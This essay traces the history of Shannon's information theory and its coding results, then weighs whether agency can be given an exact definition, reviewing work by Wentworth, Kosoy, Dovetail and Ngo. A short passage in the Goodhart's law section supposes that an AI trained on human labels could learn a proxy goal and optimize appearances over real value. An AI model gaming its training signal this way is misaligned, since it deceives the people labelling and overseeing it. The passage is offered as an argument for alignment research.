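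Meanwhile, other engineers had produced effects that no theory covered. In 1936 Edwin Armstrong showed that a radio signal suffers less from noise when it occupies a much wider band. Homer Dudley's vocoder, which he described in 1939, sent speech over a narrower band. It analysed speech into a few slowly changing control signals, sent only those, and used them to drive a speaking machine at the far end. There was evidently a trade-off between bandwidth, noise and the content of a message, but nobody knew exactly how they were related. Pierce thought that engineers had neither formulated their problem successfully nor found a way to measure what they were transmitting.

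### Guns and ciphers

Shannon joined Bell Laboratories in 1941 and spent the war on military problems, including how to aim anti-aircraft guns. The instruments that tracked enemy planes were inaccurate, and the gun had to fire at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked out a statistical way to filter the errors from the track. Engineers called his restricted report the "Yellow Peril" because of its yellow cover and frightening mathematics. Shannon read it, and he and others in Hendrik Bode's group at Bell Labs devised a more practical method. In their own report, they noted an "obvious analogy" between smoothing a plane's track and separating a signal from noise on a telephone line.

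Shannon also worked on cryptography. Bell Labs was building the X System, which encrypted telephone calls between Washington and London. It measured the height of the speech wave at regular intervals, rounded each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels, and combined the results with a random key. Shannon's job was to check that nobody could break the encryption. The project showed that a continuous signal such as speech could be sent as digits, years before he published a theory that treats every message this way.

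The letter to Bush shows that Shannon was thinking about communication before he did any secret work. Many people have inferred that information theory grew out of codebreaking, because the phrase "information theory" appears in his confidential 1945 report, "A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography". But Shannon said that the report included a good deal of information theory he had already worked out.

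Statistical mechanics seems to have contributed less than the word "entropy" suggests. Ludwig Boltzmann and Willard Gibbs had used a formula of the same form as Shannon's for the disorder of a physical system. According to a popular story, John von Neumann advised Shannon to borrow the name because most people don't know what entropy is, so he would win every argument. Shannon told Price he was quite sure this had not happened. In the 1945 report he described the formula only as a measure of uncertainty, so he probably made the connection to physics late. When he wrote the 1948 paper, he also did not know that the physicist Leo Szilard had linked entropy with information in 1929. Probability theory was more important, because mathematicians already had a theory of random processes in which each step depends on the steps before, and Shannon could use it for English text almost unchanged.

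AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, ran nearly all of the American telephone system. Its engineers had come to see text, speech and pictures as electrical signals that the same network might carry. After the war they were experimenting with pulse-code modulation, which sends speech as a series of on-off pulses, and Pierce remembered much talk, some of it mistaken, about how to judge such schemes. Shannon worked on a general theory at night and at home, though Bell Labs had not asked him for one. In 1947 he showed a colleague, Brockway McMillan, a sketch of points joined by fans of lines and asked for help proving a theorem about reliable communication. McMillan could not tell what he was supposed to prove. Shannon later blamed the delay in publishing on laziness.

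### Other capacity formulas of 1948

Engineers knew Shannon best for the formula W log2(1 + P/N), the capacity in bits per second of a line with bandwidth W, signal power P and white noise of power N. By Nyquist's rule, the line can carry 2W pulses a second, so its capacity is ½ log2(1 + P/N) bits per pulse. Several other people published very similar formulas in the same year.

Most of them argued by counting levels. Suppose that a transmitter can send any voltage from −7 to 7, and that noise shifts the voltage by at most one volt in either direction. Levels two volts apart are then safe from confusion, and there is room for eight of them: −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. A choice among eight levels conveys three bits. If the greatest amplitude is A and the greatest error is Δ, the same argument gives

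log2(1 + A/Δ) bits per pulse.

Textbooks call this Hartley's rule. Rioul and Magossi found that Hartley's paper mentions neither noise nor a limit on amplitude, and traced the attribution to a 1951 survey and a 1965 textbook. The French engineer Jacques Laplume published the argument in April 1948, and Stanford Goldman followed in May. In June, C. W. Earp published it and William Tuller defended a thesis that contained it. André Clavier published it in December.

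Rioul and Magossi show that the rule agrees exactly with Shannon's formula, even though it uses a ratio of amplitudes rather than powers. In the example, the average power of the eight levels is the mean of their squares, which is 21. Noise spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a power of 1/3. So P/N is 63, and ½ log2(1 + 63) is again three bits.

This crude argument gives the right formula, at least for noise that never exceeds a fixed size. But the noise in a real telephone line has no maximum size, so a large enough disturbance can turn any level into any other. Anyone who counts levels must therefore use a rule of thumb to decide which ones a receiver can "reasonably" tell apart. Only Shannon's matching bounds removed the need for that rule.

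Wiener came closest. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he used probabilities and a measure almost identical to Shannon's entropy, calculated how much the received signal reveals about the transmitted one, and arrived at the same capacity formula. But as Rioul and Magossi observe, his definition did not rest on any precise communication problem, and he had no theorem about what the quantity was the capacity for. Pierce had heard from competent people that Wiener never found out what Shannon had done because he thought he already knew. Alan Turing also had a similar measure, with a unit called the "ban" that he had invented while breaking German ciphers, but when he and Shannon met at Bell Labs in 1943 they could not talk about secret work. Shannon recalled that Turing didn't think Shannon's ideas were heading in the right direction.

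Lars Lundheim, who reviewed some of these derivations, thought the time was ripe for them. Robert McEliece, a prominent information theorist, thought it was not, because even communication specialists could not at first see the significance of Shannon's results. The rival derivations were also not fully independent. Tuller learned in 1946 that Shannon was working on the subject, but did not learn the details, and Goldman first heard of the formula from Tuller. Clavier and Shannon both spoke at a meeting in New York in November 1947. I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology* reports Rioul's view that the time was ripe, although some of the rival results were inexact or drew on Shannon's earlier work, and everyone except Laplume moved in the same circles.

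Lundheim was writing about the formula and McEliece about the theory as a whole, and both seem to be right. Engineers were ready for a formula that related bandwidth, noise and speed, and would have had one without Shannon. But there is no sign that anyone else was about to prove the coding theorem. This difference matters for researchers who hope that several lines of work on agency will converge on one definition. Half a dozen people agreed on the formula in 1948, but their agreement did not establish that it was a limit.

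### Engineers and mathematicians

Many engineers took to the theory quickly. A month after the first half of the paper appeared, a researcher at one company wrote to ask for half a dozen copies. Robert Fano began teaching a course on the subject at MIT in spring 1951, and that May the Institute of Radio Engineers set up a professional group for it. Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's electronics laboratory, said in 1953 that before the theory, engineers had been like petroleum engineers without a unit such as the gallon. Other engineers resisted it. David Slepian, a mathematician at Bell Labs, remembered that "the old school of engineers thought it was nonsense".

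The theory's enthusiasts had trouble applying it. *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* (Varshney, 2004) describes several of their difficulties. Good codes needed equipment too complicated to build, and Shannon conceded that this made one of his own schemes for telephone memories impractical. Two engineers, Arthur Horton and Earle Vaughan, studied how to send numbers of about ten digits over telephone lines and found that the choice of code hardly mattered for such short messages. Edgar Gilbert, also at Bell Labs, objected in 1952 that the coding theorem guaranteed only a small average error, so errors might still be frequent for a particular telephone number.

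Mathematicians were slower to take an interest. Joseph Doob, a leading authority on probability, reviewed the paper in 1949 and found it "suggestive throughout, rather than mathematical". He added that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Doob had a point, since some of the proofs were only outlines and Shannon admitted to taking "occasional liberties" with limits, which he said were justifiable in all cases of practical interest.

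The proofs came during the next decade. McMillan, who had not understood the 1947 sketch, understood the paper, and in 1953 he restated the theory more rigorously for statisticians. Aleksandr Khinchin published an account in the Soviet Union the same year. Fano challenged his students to improve on Shannon's proofs, and in 1954 an MIT student, Amiel Feinstein, gave a rigorous proof of the theorem for noisy channels. Some mathematicians still wondered whether a code chosen at random was really a code. In 1957 Jacob Wolfowitz proved a version of the theorem that covers the probability of error for every codeword, which also dealt with Gilbert's complaint.

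None of this work overturned a theorem. In 1998, the information theorist Thomas Cover judged that Shannon had been right in every assertion, and that others could complete his proofs along the lines he had laid down. Rigour therefore came five to ten years after the theory and changed little. This does not show that a theory of agency can postpone its proofs in the same way. Doob could complain of missing steps because Shannon had stated exactly what he claimed to prove, whereas a definition of agency without a theorem contains no such claim for a critic to check.

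### The entropy of English

Shannon defined the entropy of a source in 1948, but it was hard to measure. His estimate for English that year was more than two bits per letter. In 1951 he published a new estimate based on a guessing game, in which a subject sees the beginning of a passage and guesses each following letter in turn. If the first guess is usually right, each letter adds little information, and Shannon used the numbers of guesses to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy. According to Varshney, one of his favourite test sentences began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The new estimate was about one bit per letter, with a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.3.

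Later experiments with people have given similar figures. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports 1.20 bits per character for Ukrainian, compared with 1.22 for English in a 2019 experiment, even though the Ukrainian alphabet is larger. Both experiments ran online, where some participants cheated or lost interest, so more careful measurements would probably give lower figures.

Language models can play the same game on far longer passages. A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so one can use it to encode the text, and the average length of the code is an upper bound on the entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tried four models on text from the internet. With 100 preceding characters as context, the code length was within Shannon's 1951 bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters,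 the longest context tested, with no sign of levelling off, whereas Shannon had thought that the entropy stopped falling at about 100. The entropy might even approach zero for very long texts, as Wolfgang Hilberg had conjectured. For poems, however, the code length did seem to level off.

Seventy-five years after Shannon's experiment, the entropy of English, the best-known example of entropy, still has no settled value. Pierce thought that the probabilities of English text "do not exist in any precise sense". This has done the theory surprisingly little harm. Somebody can compress a file with a code that works on files of that sort, without knowing the true entropy of English. Channels are also much easier to measure than languages, since an engineer can measure the power of the signal and of the noise with instruments. A definition of agency might similarly be useful even if nobody could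 measure the agency of a person or a company, as long as somebody could measure it in simpler systems.

### From Hamming to polar codes

It took engineers much longer to build codes that approached capacity. They measure a system's distance from capacity in decibels of extra signal power. A system three decibels from the limit uses about twice the power it needs, and one ten decibels away uses ten times the power it needs. *Channel Coding: The Road to Channel Capacity* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes how this distance shrank on channels with white noise. When binary digits are sent without a code and one error in 100,000 is acceptable, the distance is 7.8 decibels.

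Hamming's codes made only a small difference. One with blocks of 31 digits saves 0.9 decibels when the receiver rounds each incoming signal to a zero or a one before decoding. For the next two decades most coding theorists used algebra to find codes in which any two codewords differ in as many places as possible. Such codes guarantee that a receiver can correct a certain number of errors, and this approach produced the Reed–Solomon codes that later protected compact discs. But reaching capacity turned out to require codes that behave more like random ones.

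Robert Gallager found such codes at MIT in the early 1960s. Like Hamming, he added digits so that certain groups of digits contained an even number of ones, but he used long blocks and made each group very small. The decoder starts with an estimate of how likely each digit is to be a one. It uses each group to revise the estimates for the digits in that group, and repeats this until the estimates settle. Computers of the time could not do this for blocks of useful length, and other researchers largely forgot the codes for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney find the neglect understandable in the 1960s and 1970s but harder to explain in the 1980s.

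By then, some theorists had given up on coding. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, one speaker argued that the field was dead. Irwin Jacobs, who had co-founded a coding company, held out an integrated circuit and said that it was the future of coding. Codes were already improving in practice. In 1968 the space probe Pioneer 9 had carried a code that, in Guizzo's account, allowed receivers on Earth to pick up its signal from 40 per cent farther away. During the 1970s NASA adopted a combination of two codes, one inside the other, that came within 2.5 decibels of the limit.

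In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, two French engineers little known to coding theorists, announced a scheme that came within 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit. Guizzo (2004) reports in *Closing in on the Perfect Code* that many experts found the claim too preposterous to be worth reading, and some assumed that the pair had made a three-decibel error. Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. In these "turbo codes", one encoder calculates check digits from the message, and another does the same with the message in a scrambled order. At the receiver, two decoders exchange estimates of how likely each digit is to be a 0 or a 1, typically four to ten times, until the estimates agree. Berrou and Glavieux took the idea from feedback in electronic amplifiers rather than from a theorem.

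The success of turbo codes led David MacKay and Daniel Spielman to rediscover Gallager's codes independently. In 2001, a refined version with blocks of ten million bits came within 0.04 decibels of the Shannon limit in simulation.

| Scheme | Distance from the limit | Power used, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
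| Refined Gallager code, 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 |

There was still no proof that codes of this practical kind reach capacity, except on channels that lose digits without altering them. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008; journal version 2009) gave a proof for a new family called polar codes. Suppose that a channel loses half its digits at random, and the receiver can see which are missing. The sender has two digits, a and b. It uses the channel once to send b, and once to send a zero if a and b are equal or a one if they differ. The receiver can work out a only if both transmissions arrive, which has a probability of 1/4. Once it knows a, it can work out b if at least one arrives, which has a probability of 3/4. The two uses of the channel, which each had a probability of 1/2 of delivering a digit, now act as one worse channel and one better one, and the average is still 1/2.

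Repeating the step gives four channels with success rates of 1/16, 7/16, 9/16 and 15/16. After many repetitions, nearly all the channels are either almost perfect or almost useless, and the share of almost perfect ones approaches the original channel's capacity, in this case one half. The sender puts the message on the almost perfect channels and fills the others with digits the receiver already knows. Arıkan proved that the method works at any rate below capacity on every symmetric channel with binary input, including the one that flips 11 per cent of its digits. Encoding and decoding a block of N digits take a number of steps proportional to N log N.

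For most of the sixty years after Shannon's theorem, the theory gave engineers less than they had hoped for. Pierce recalled in 1973 that they had expected to work out how to do particular things by routine mathematics, and usually couldn't. He thought they had gained wisdom more than knowledge. Inventors stopped proposing systems that the theory showed to be impossible, and people who were six decibels from the limit knew that it was worth carrying on. The limit also let the experts who disbelieved Berrou and Glavieux judge exactly how remarkable the claimed result was.

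### Six possible conditions for success

Historians can document that each of the following conditions was present, but whether Shannon's theory depended on each one is a matter of interpretation. There is only one such theory to examine, although the rival work of 1948 and the early attempts to apply the theory allow a few comparisons.

1. The task had a checkable result. One can compare the message that arrives with the message that left and count the errors, which is how other laboratories settled the argument about turbo codes. The case of Wiener suggests that this mattered to the theory as well as to its users. He had nearly the same measure as Shannon, without a definite task, and did not find the coding theorem. That is one comparison between two people with different interests, so it is suggestive at most.

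2. A difficult part of the everyday concept, meaning, could be left out. Both Hartley and Shannon explicitly did so, and the telephone network carried messages perfectly well without anyone's having a theory of what they meant. Hartley's example shows that the omission was not enough by itself to produce the theory. That it was necessary is an interpretation, though a plausible one, because nobody has produced theorems of comparable power about meaning.

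3. Partial measures and suitable mathematics already existed. This has the best documentary support. Shannon cited Nyquist and Hartley in his opening paragraph, acknowledged Wiener, and took his model of a source from the theory of random processes. Historians cannot say how much each contributed, and Shannon's own recollections do not quite agree with one another.

4. Matching bounds singled out one quantity. This is a mathematical fact, and it distinguishes Shannon's work from every other capacity formula of 1948. It is less clear that it explains the theory's early popularity. Engineers were using the formula before mathematicians had accepted the proofs, and Pierce noted that a gap often remained between the upper and lower bounds for practical problems, without making the theory useless.

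5. Averages over long messages made the details drop out. Shannon's proofs rely on this, and in 1955 Peter Elias showed that a small probability of error near capacity actually requires long blocks. Here there is also something close to a test. When Horton and Vaughan studied messages of ten digits, the theory had nothing useful to offer them. Of the six conditions, this is the one whose necessity is best established, at least for theorems of Shannon's kind.

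6. A working technology needed the answer. Telephone lines, encrypted speech and pulse-code modulation gave Shannon his examples, and a community of engineers was waiting to read the result. Yet his employer had not commissioned the theory, and the codes that fulfilled its promise had to wait for cheap microchips. The technology clearly helped the theory to spread and, eventually, to prove its worth. Whether Shannon could have conceived it without the technology is a guess.

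## The case that agency can be made precise in the same way

Researchers who cite information theory as a precedent seldom ask what its success depended on. They usually start by arguing that anyone who builds powerful AI will want exact definitions of goals, values and agency, and that the history of "information" shows a vague word can be defined exactly. Wentworth has developed this argument in the most detail.

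### Goodhart's law and the nail factory

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth considers the most obvious way to make an AI behave well, which is for people to label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad and for developers to train a system to pursue the good ones. Developers already train chatbots roughly this way, by rewarding answers that people prefer.

People sometimes label bad things as good, so training also rewards the system for things that only look good. But the method can fail even if every label is correct, because the system may learn a goal that fits the labels during training but conflicts with them in new circumstances. For example, evolution selected people for how many descendants they left, but the desires that evolved lead reliably to descendants only in surroundings like those of their ancestors. People can now satisfy their desire for sex without conceiving by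 using condoms.

Neither fault need do much harm while the system stays close to familiar situations, but both become harmful when somebody optimizes hard. Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet factory whose planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made, and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got nails like lumps of steel. Number and weight were both tolerable measures of output until managers had a reason to exploit them. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a proxy for something valued stops being a good proxy once somebody makes it the target. In the extreme case, a powerful AI trained to make things look good might build a world that looks wonderful to the people doing the labelling but has nothing of value beneath the appearance.

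Wentworth thinks that Shannon's mutual information is a counterexample to the common view that every measure is a proxy and will fail if optimized hard enough.

### A radio leak with zero correlation

Suppose engineers are designing secure electronic equipment and worry that it gives off a faint radio signal. They design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary reads the internal signals anyway, using more complicated statistics than correlation. If the engineers had instead made the mutual information between the radio signal and the internal signals zero, no adversary could have learned anything about the internal signals from the radio signal, however clever the analysis.

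A small example shows how the two measures come apart. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². The average of X is zero. The average of XY, which is X³, is also zero, because −1 and 1 cancel. The covariance is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y, so it is zero, and therefore so is the correlation. But Y depends entirely on X. It is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so its entropy is

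H(Y) = −2/3 log2 2/3 − 1/3 log2 1/3 ≈ 0.39 + 0.53 = 0.92 bits.

Once X is known, no uncertainty about Y remains, so the mutual information is also about 0.92 bits. An adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that the secret is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that it is −1 or 1. The leak raises the chance that the adversary's best guess is right from one in three to two in three.

Correlation misses the leak because it detects only a linear trend between X and Y. Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, so that no value of Y changes the probabilities of X. In that case, nothing an adversary calculates from Y can reveal anything about X, because processing a signal can't add information about its source. Shannon's converse relies on the same fact.

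Wentworth had told a longer version of this fictional story a year earlier, in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021). The statistician Karl Pearson suggests correlation as a general measure of information, Bell's engineers follow advice to rely on it for secret military messages, and the enemy reads them. The story includes a realistic attempt at repair, in which the engineers could keep correlation but also require that functions of X and Y, such as squares and sines, be uncorrelated. In the example above, checking X² against Y would reveal the leak. But a determined adversary would look for a function that had not been checked, and the list of requirements would keep growing. To be safe, the engineers would have to check every function of X against every function of Y, and passing all those checks amounts to having zero mutual information.

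According to Wentworth, mutual information succeeds because it measures something people already cared about. It is exactly the average number of bits a sender saves in describing X to a receiver who already knows Y. Correlation also has sensible properties (its square is zero for independent variables, one for a perfect straight-line relationship, and the same in both directions), but nobody derived it from a question about messages. Shannon's axioms likewise list sensible properties, whereas his coding theorems answer a question about messages.

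### Is mutual information ever zero?

Readers of the 2022 post criticized the example. One objected that the mutual information between two parts of a physical device is never exactly zero, and that nobody could confirm it if it were. For example, if two independent fair coins each land heads, heads, tails, an estimate from those three tosses gives a mutual information of 0.92 bits, even though the true value is zero.

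Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems concern generalization, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is within a small amount ε of the true value for every possible plan. The plan with the highest proxy score then has a true value at most 2ε below the best available, since the proxy can overrate the chosen plan by ε and underrate the best one by ε. A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere therefore does little damage. Now take a million plans with true values between 0 and 10, and a proxy that is exactly right about all but one of them, a worthless plan that it rates at 11. This proxy is almost perfect on average, but anyone who maximizes it will choose the worthless plan.

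The reply works for the radio. If one signal carries 0.0001 bits about a secret, a standard inequality implies that no analysis of that signal can raise the chance of guessing the secret by more than 0.6 percentage points. A signal that has zero correlation with the secret can still leak 0.92 bits. The engineers still have to decide how small a leak is small enough, because a million signals carrying 0.0001 bits each could together carry up to 100 bits.

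Wentworth also answered the complaint that nobody can confirm that mutual information is zero. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but programmers routinely write programs that do. Likewise, engineers can design a device that leaks very little without being able to calculate the mutual information of an arbitrary device. The objector was not satisfied, because a programmer can read the whole program, while an engineer knows a physical device only through a limited number of measurements.

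Another reader's objection seems more damaging. Suppose the key is one random bit, the device's power consumption is another, and the radio signal is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Neither the radio signal nor the power consumption alone carries any information about the key, but an adversary who measures both can work out the key. The engineers should have required zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe. The definition is still sound, but the engineers can't use it to determine what the adversary can observe.

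Mutual information can also be too strict. Most encryption in everyday use relies on short keys, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted text carries a good deal of information about the message, but extracting it would take more computation than anybody has. Mutual information therefore measures what an adversary with unlimited computing power could learn, and an engineer who relies on it errs on the side of caution. These qualifications don't undermine Wentworth's main point that at least one everyday concept has a definition an opponent can't exploit, as long as its assumptions hold.

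### How to recognize a True Name

Wentworth asks for two kinds of evidence that a definition is a True Name. The same definition should turn up in many different instances of the concept, and proofs and experiments should show that systems satisfying the definition also have the other properties people expect of them. Alex Turner makes a related suggestion in his essay *Math that clicks*, with information as the practice problem. He imagines a castaway who can't look up Shannon and has to formalize what it means to gain information. The castaway might start from the idea that you gain information as you become more confident in the true hypothesis. Turner, who credits Andrew Critch with the idea, advises looking for a correspondence in both directions, from the everyday notion to the mathematics and back.

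Values are the most important concept for alignment, but Wentworth does not propose starting with them. Defining human values might be unnecessary if someone could define a "pointer" to them, meaning a procedure that finds them. A competitive market similarly identifies which nails are worth buying without anyone defining a good nail. Definitions of optimizers and goals would also let developers inspect a trained system for a goal they did not intend.

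In the comments, Wentworth explained how even a simple remark about values, such as that Alice and Bob both want an apple, leads to questions about agency. One might formalize wanting with a utility function. In the standard theory, that function applies to variables in Alice's model of the world, so one needs to define what a world model is. One of those variables must also correspond to the actual apple, or Alice would want only a certain pattern in her own senses. For these reasons, world models and abstraction are on Wentworth's list of wanted definitions, which also includes embeddedness (an agent's being part of the world it acts on).

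Wentworth expects researchers to confirm these definitions as a set. Someone trying to define force in 1665 could have measured it by how far a spring stretches, but the main reason to trust the modern definition is that force equals mass times acceleration across many experiments. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he applies this reasoning to agency, which he treats as a name for a cluster of concepts including intelligence, optimization and world models.

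The interview also gives examples that a definition should cover. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards sugar. It keeps going while the concentration is rising, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain only chemical quantities and feedback loops. There is no accepted method for recovering the cell's goal or its model of the world from those equations. Wentworth sees the same gap with neural networks, whose numbers can all be inspected but are too many to understand directly. He argues that people's intuition must come from something in the system, and that if they can understand the system intuitively, they can also understand it mathematically. That is optimistic, since people also see things that aren't there, such as faces in clouds.

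Financial markets are a better example, because there a definition failed the test. Coherence theorems in decision theory seem to imply that a trader must behave like a maximizer of expected utility if nobody can extract free money from it. It is very hard to extract free money from a good market, so Wentworth looked for the market's utility function, and found a result in economics showing that in general there isn't one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now exchange one for the other depends on which traders became richer along the way. If the people who like Apple became richer, each Apple share will trade for more Google shares. The theorems assume that a trader's preferences don't depend on this kind of history.

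Wentworth concludes that the mathematics of ideal agents needs correcting. One could equally conclude that a market isn't an agent, just as zoologists decided that a whale isn't a fish. Wentworth's test doesn't settle which conclusion to choose, although a theorem that held for bacteria, people and markets would be a strong reason to count all three as agents.

### Natural latents

Among the concepts on the list, abstraction has produced the work that most resembles Shannon's. Wentworth and David Lorell call a variable a natural latent of two parts of the world if it meets two requirements:

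1. Once somebody knows the variable, neither part gives any further information about the other.
2. Either part is enough by itself to determine the variable.

Suppose Alice sees the results of coin tosses A and B, and Bob sees the results of A and C. The result of A is a natural latent because it accounts for everything their observations have in common, and each of them can determine it from what they saw.

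The definition leads to a short uniqueness theorem. Let L be any variable that meets requirement 1 and M any variable that meets requirement 2. Given L, the two parts are independent. But M can be calculated from either part, so given L, two independent calculations always produce the same answer. That is possible only if L determines the answer, so M is a function of L. If two observers each have a variable that meets both requirements, each variable determines the other, so the observers have the same concept under different labels. This would help with alignment by giving a reason to expect an AI's concepts, for example of a tree, to match a person's.

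The theorem somewhat resembles Shannon's matching bounds. A variable that meets requirement 1 must have at least as much entropy as the mutual information between the two parts, and one that meets requirement 2 can't have more. However, every channel has a capacity, while natural latents often don't exist. The input and output of the channel that flips 11 per cent of its digits share half a bit of information, but the output doesn't reveal any fact about the input with certainty, so no variable meets both requirements. Wentworth and Lorell have also proved versions that allow small errors and so cover more cases. How many human concepts are natural latents, even approximately, is an empirical question.

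### Useful theories that calculate nothing

In *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail hopes that good definitions of agency, if researchers find them, will redirect engineers' efforts, as Shannon's and Turing's work did. Dovetail does not expect the definitions to yield numbers that an engineer can put straight into a design, as Newton's laws do for the path of a cannonball.

A theory can also give people reason not to attempt a project. Chaos theory, combined with measurements of the atmosphere, shows how fast errors in a weather forecast grow, which is a strong reason not to attempt a detailed forecast a month ahead. Dovetail would like a comparable result about how good or bad the future is likely to be if an AI system comes close to maximizing a utility function that differs slightly from human values. Many researchers' opinions about the danger of AI depend on the answer, but no theorem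 provides it.

Dovetail mainly expects theorems about qualitative behaviour. A programmer who learns that a method's running time grows with the cube of the amount of data will often look for another method without calculating any running times. Similarly, a theorem might show that a certain way of training produces corrigible systems with a probability above zero, and later work could determine that probability. This ambition is modest, and it agrees with Pierce's recollection that information theory gave engineers more wisdom than knowledge. But inventors could use Shannon's theory to rule out impossible systems because it covered every possible code. A theorem about corrigible systems would need similar breadth before engineers could use it to decide what not to build.

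### Three informal notions with formal cores

Shannon might have been a lucky exception. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *What does the world look like the day before FAI efforts* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI) offers evidence that he wasn't. Another participant had called it preposterous to think of proving a superhuman AI safe, and compared it to proving that a particular embryo will never grow up to be an evil dictator. The commenter replied that several mysterious aspects of decision-making had turned out to have simple mathematical cores, provided that one makes certain idealizing assumptions:

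| Informal notion | Mathematical core | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Shannon information | Independent symbols from one known distribution |
| Rationality | Bayesian decision theory | Perfect deliberation, and thinking that has no side effects |
| Occam's razor | Solomonoff induction | The ability to tell whether any program will halt, and a choice of programming language |

Solomonoff induction predicts data by considering every program that could have produced them and giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out, but the commenter claims that such cores are still useful because people can use them to design and judge approximations that computers can run.

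A simple core would also make a proof of safety less far-fetched, because the proof would only have to cover the core. The proof assistant Coq works this way. It has elaborate methods of searching for proofs, but a small program checks every proof they find, so only that program has to be trustworthy.

The three theories differ in how well they work when their assumptions don't hold. Shannon extended his to sources such as English, in which each letter depends on the ones before. Bayesian decision theory runs into trouble when the agent's own reasoning is part of the world, as the example of the five- and ten-dollar bills shows. Nobody will ever have the computing power that Solomonoff induction requires. Shannon's theory is clearly the most successful of the three. Bayesian decision theory is the closest to a theory of agency, because it describes rationality, but it assumes that the agent's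 reasoning is separate from the world, an assumption that researchers in agent foundations are trying to remove.

### Kosoy's case for theory

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who leads the small Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, argues for theory without relying much on historical precedent. In her interview with Will Petillo, she says that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without a theory to explain them. A trend may hold for every system tested so far and then break, because behaviour changes abruptly at some level of ability or because developers switch to a different kind of algorithm. Developers can correct most faults by trial and error, but not one that kills everyone. She contrasts AI, where she thinks there are only correlations, with climate change, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so forecasts don't rest only on the fact that carbon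 dioxide and temperature have risen together.

Kosoy also thinks that AI is an unusually promising subject for theory, because algorithms are mathematical objects that mathematicians can study before anyone builds them, whereas a physicist can't make progress without data. But she acknowledges that mathematicians have proved that for arbitrary data no efficient method could learn what neural networks learn in practice. The networks must therefore be exploiting some regularity in the real world that nobody has yet described mathematically. Shannon also needed facts about the world, but engineers could measure them, such as the noise on a telephone line.

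Vanessa Kosoy describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to turn this description into a formal definition. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect agent, which predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, and it assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. A real agent can't assume this, because the world is larger than the agent and may contain other agents that predict its behaviour.

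Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take just that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. The agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent. Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. Kosoy has shown that such agents behave optimally in problems of this kind.

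Kosoy describes three ways the theory could affect real systems. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning to prove results about neural networks. They could use it to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they could design by analogy, as the inventors of deep Q-learning did when they adapted Q-learning, a simpler method about which mathematicians had proved theorems. In a funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, she states the goal as proving that alignment methods work "under clear, well-defined assumptions". Cryptographers already do this when they prove that a cipher is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard. What remains to be debated is whether the problem is hard.

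This work takes time, and when Petillo interviewed her, Kosoy expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, longer than many researchers would now estimate. Her group has meanwhile produced theorems that resemble Shannon's. In April 2025, Kosoy announced a paper on infra-Bayesian decision theory that gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent loses while learning, compared with one that already knows the best policy. Unlike Shannon's, these bounds do not meet, but they are close enough to show which problems such an agent can learn at a reasonable rate.

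## The case that agency is a different kind of concept

Sceptics can accept all of Shannon's theorems and still doubt that agency will ever have a theory like his. Only some useful concepts turn out to have a short, exact theory, and the fact that information has one is weak evidence that agency does too.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave this doubt its best-known form in 2018 by comparing momentum with biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but they can't write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo didn't think such an equation existed. An animal's fitness depends on its whole body, all its genes and everything around it, so a full formula would have to describe all of that.

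Ngo called the belief that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold it tend to look for one ideal theory of decisions, to expect that advanced AI will be an "agent", and to think contradictory preferences are bad even when they cause no trouble. Ngo did not claim that these ideas were all false. His main reason for doubting realism was that intelligence looks messy in the cases we can examine, which are people, animals and neural networks. People's ability to cope with situations that evolution never prepared them for need not mean that intelligence follows a neat general principle. Rabbits have also thrived on continents where they did not evolve, and people don't take this as evidence that fitness has a simple formula.

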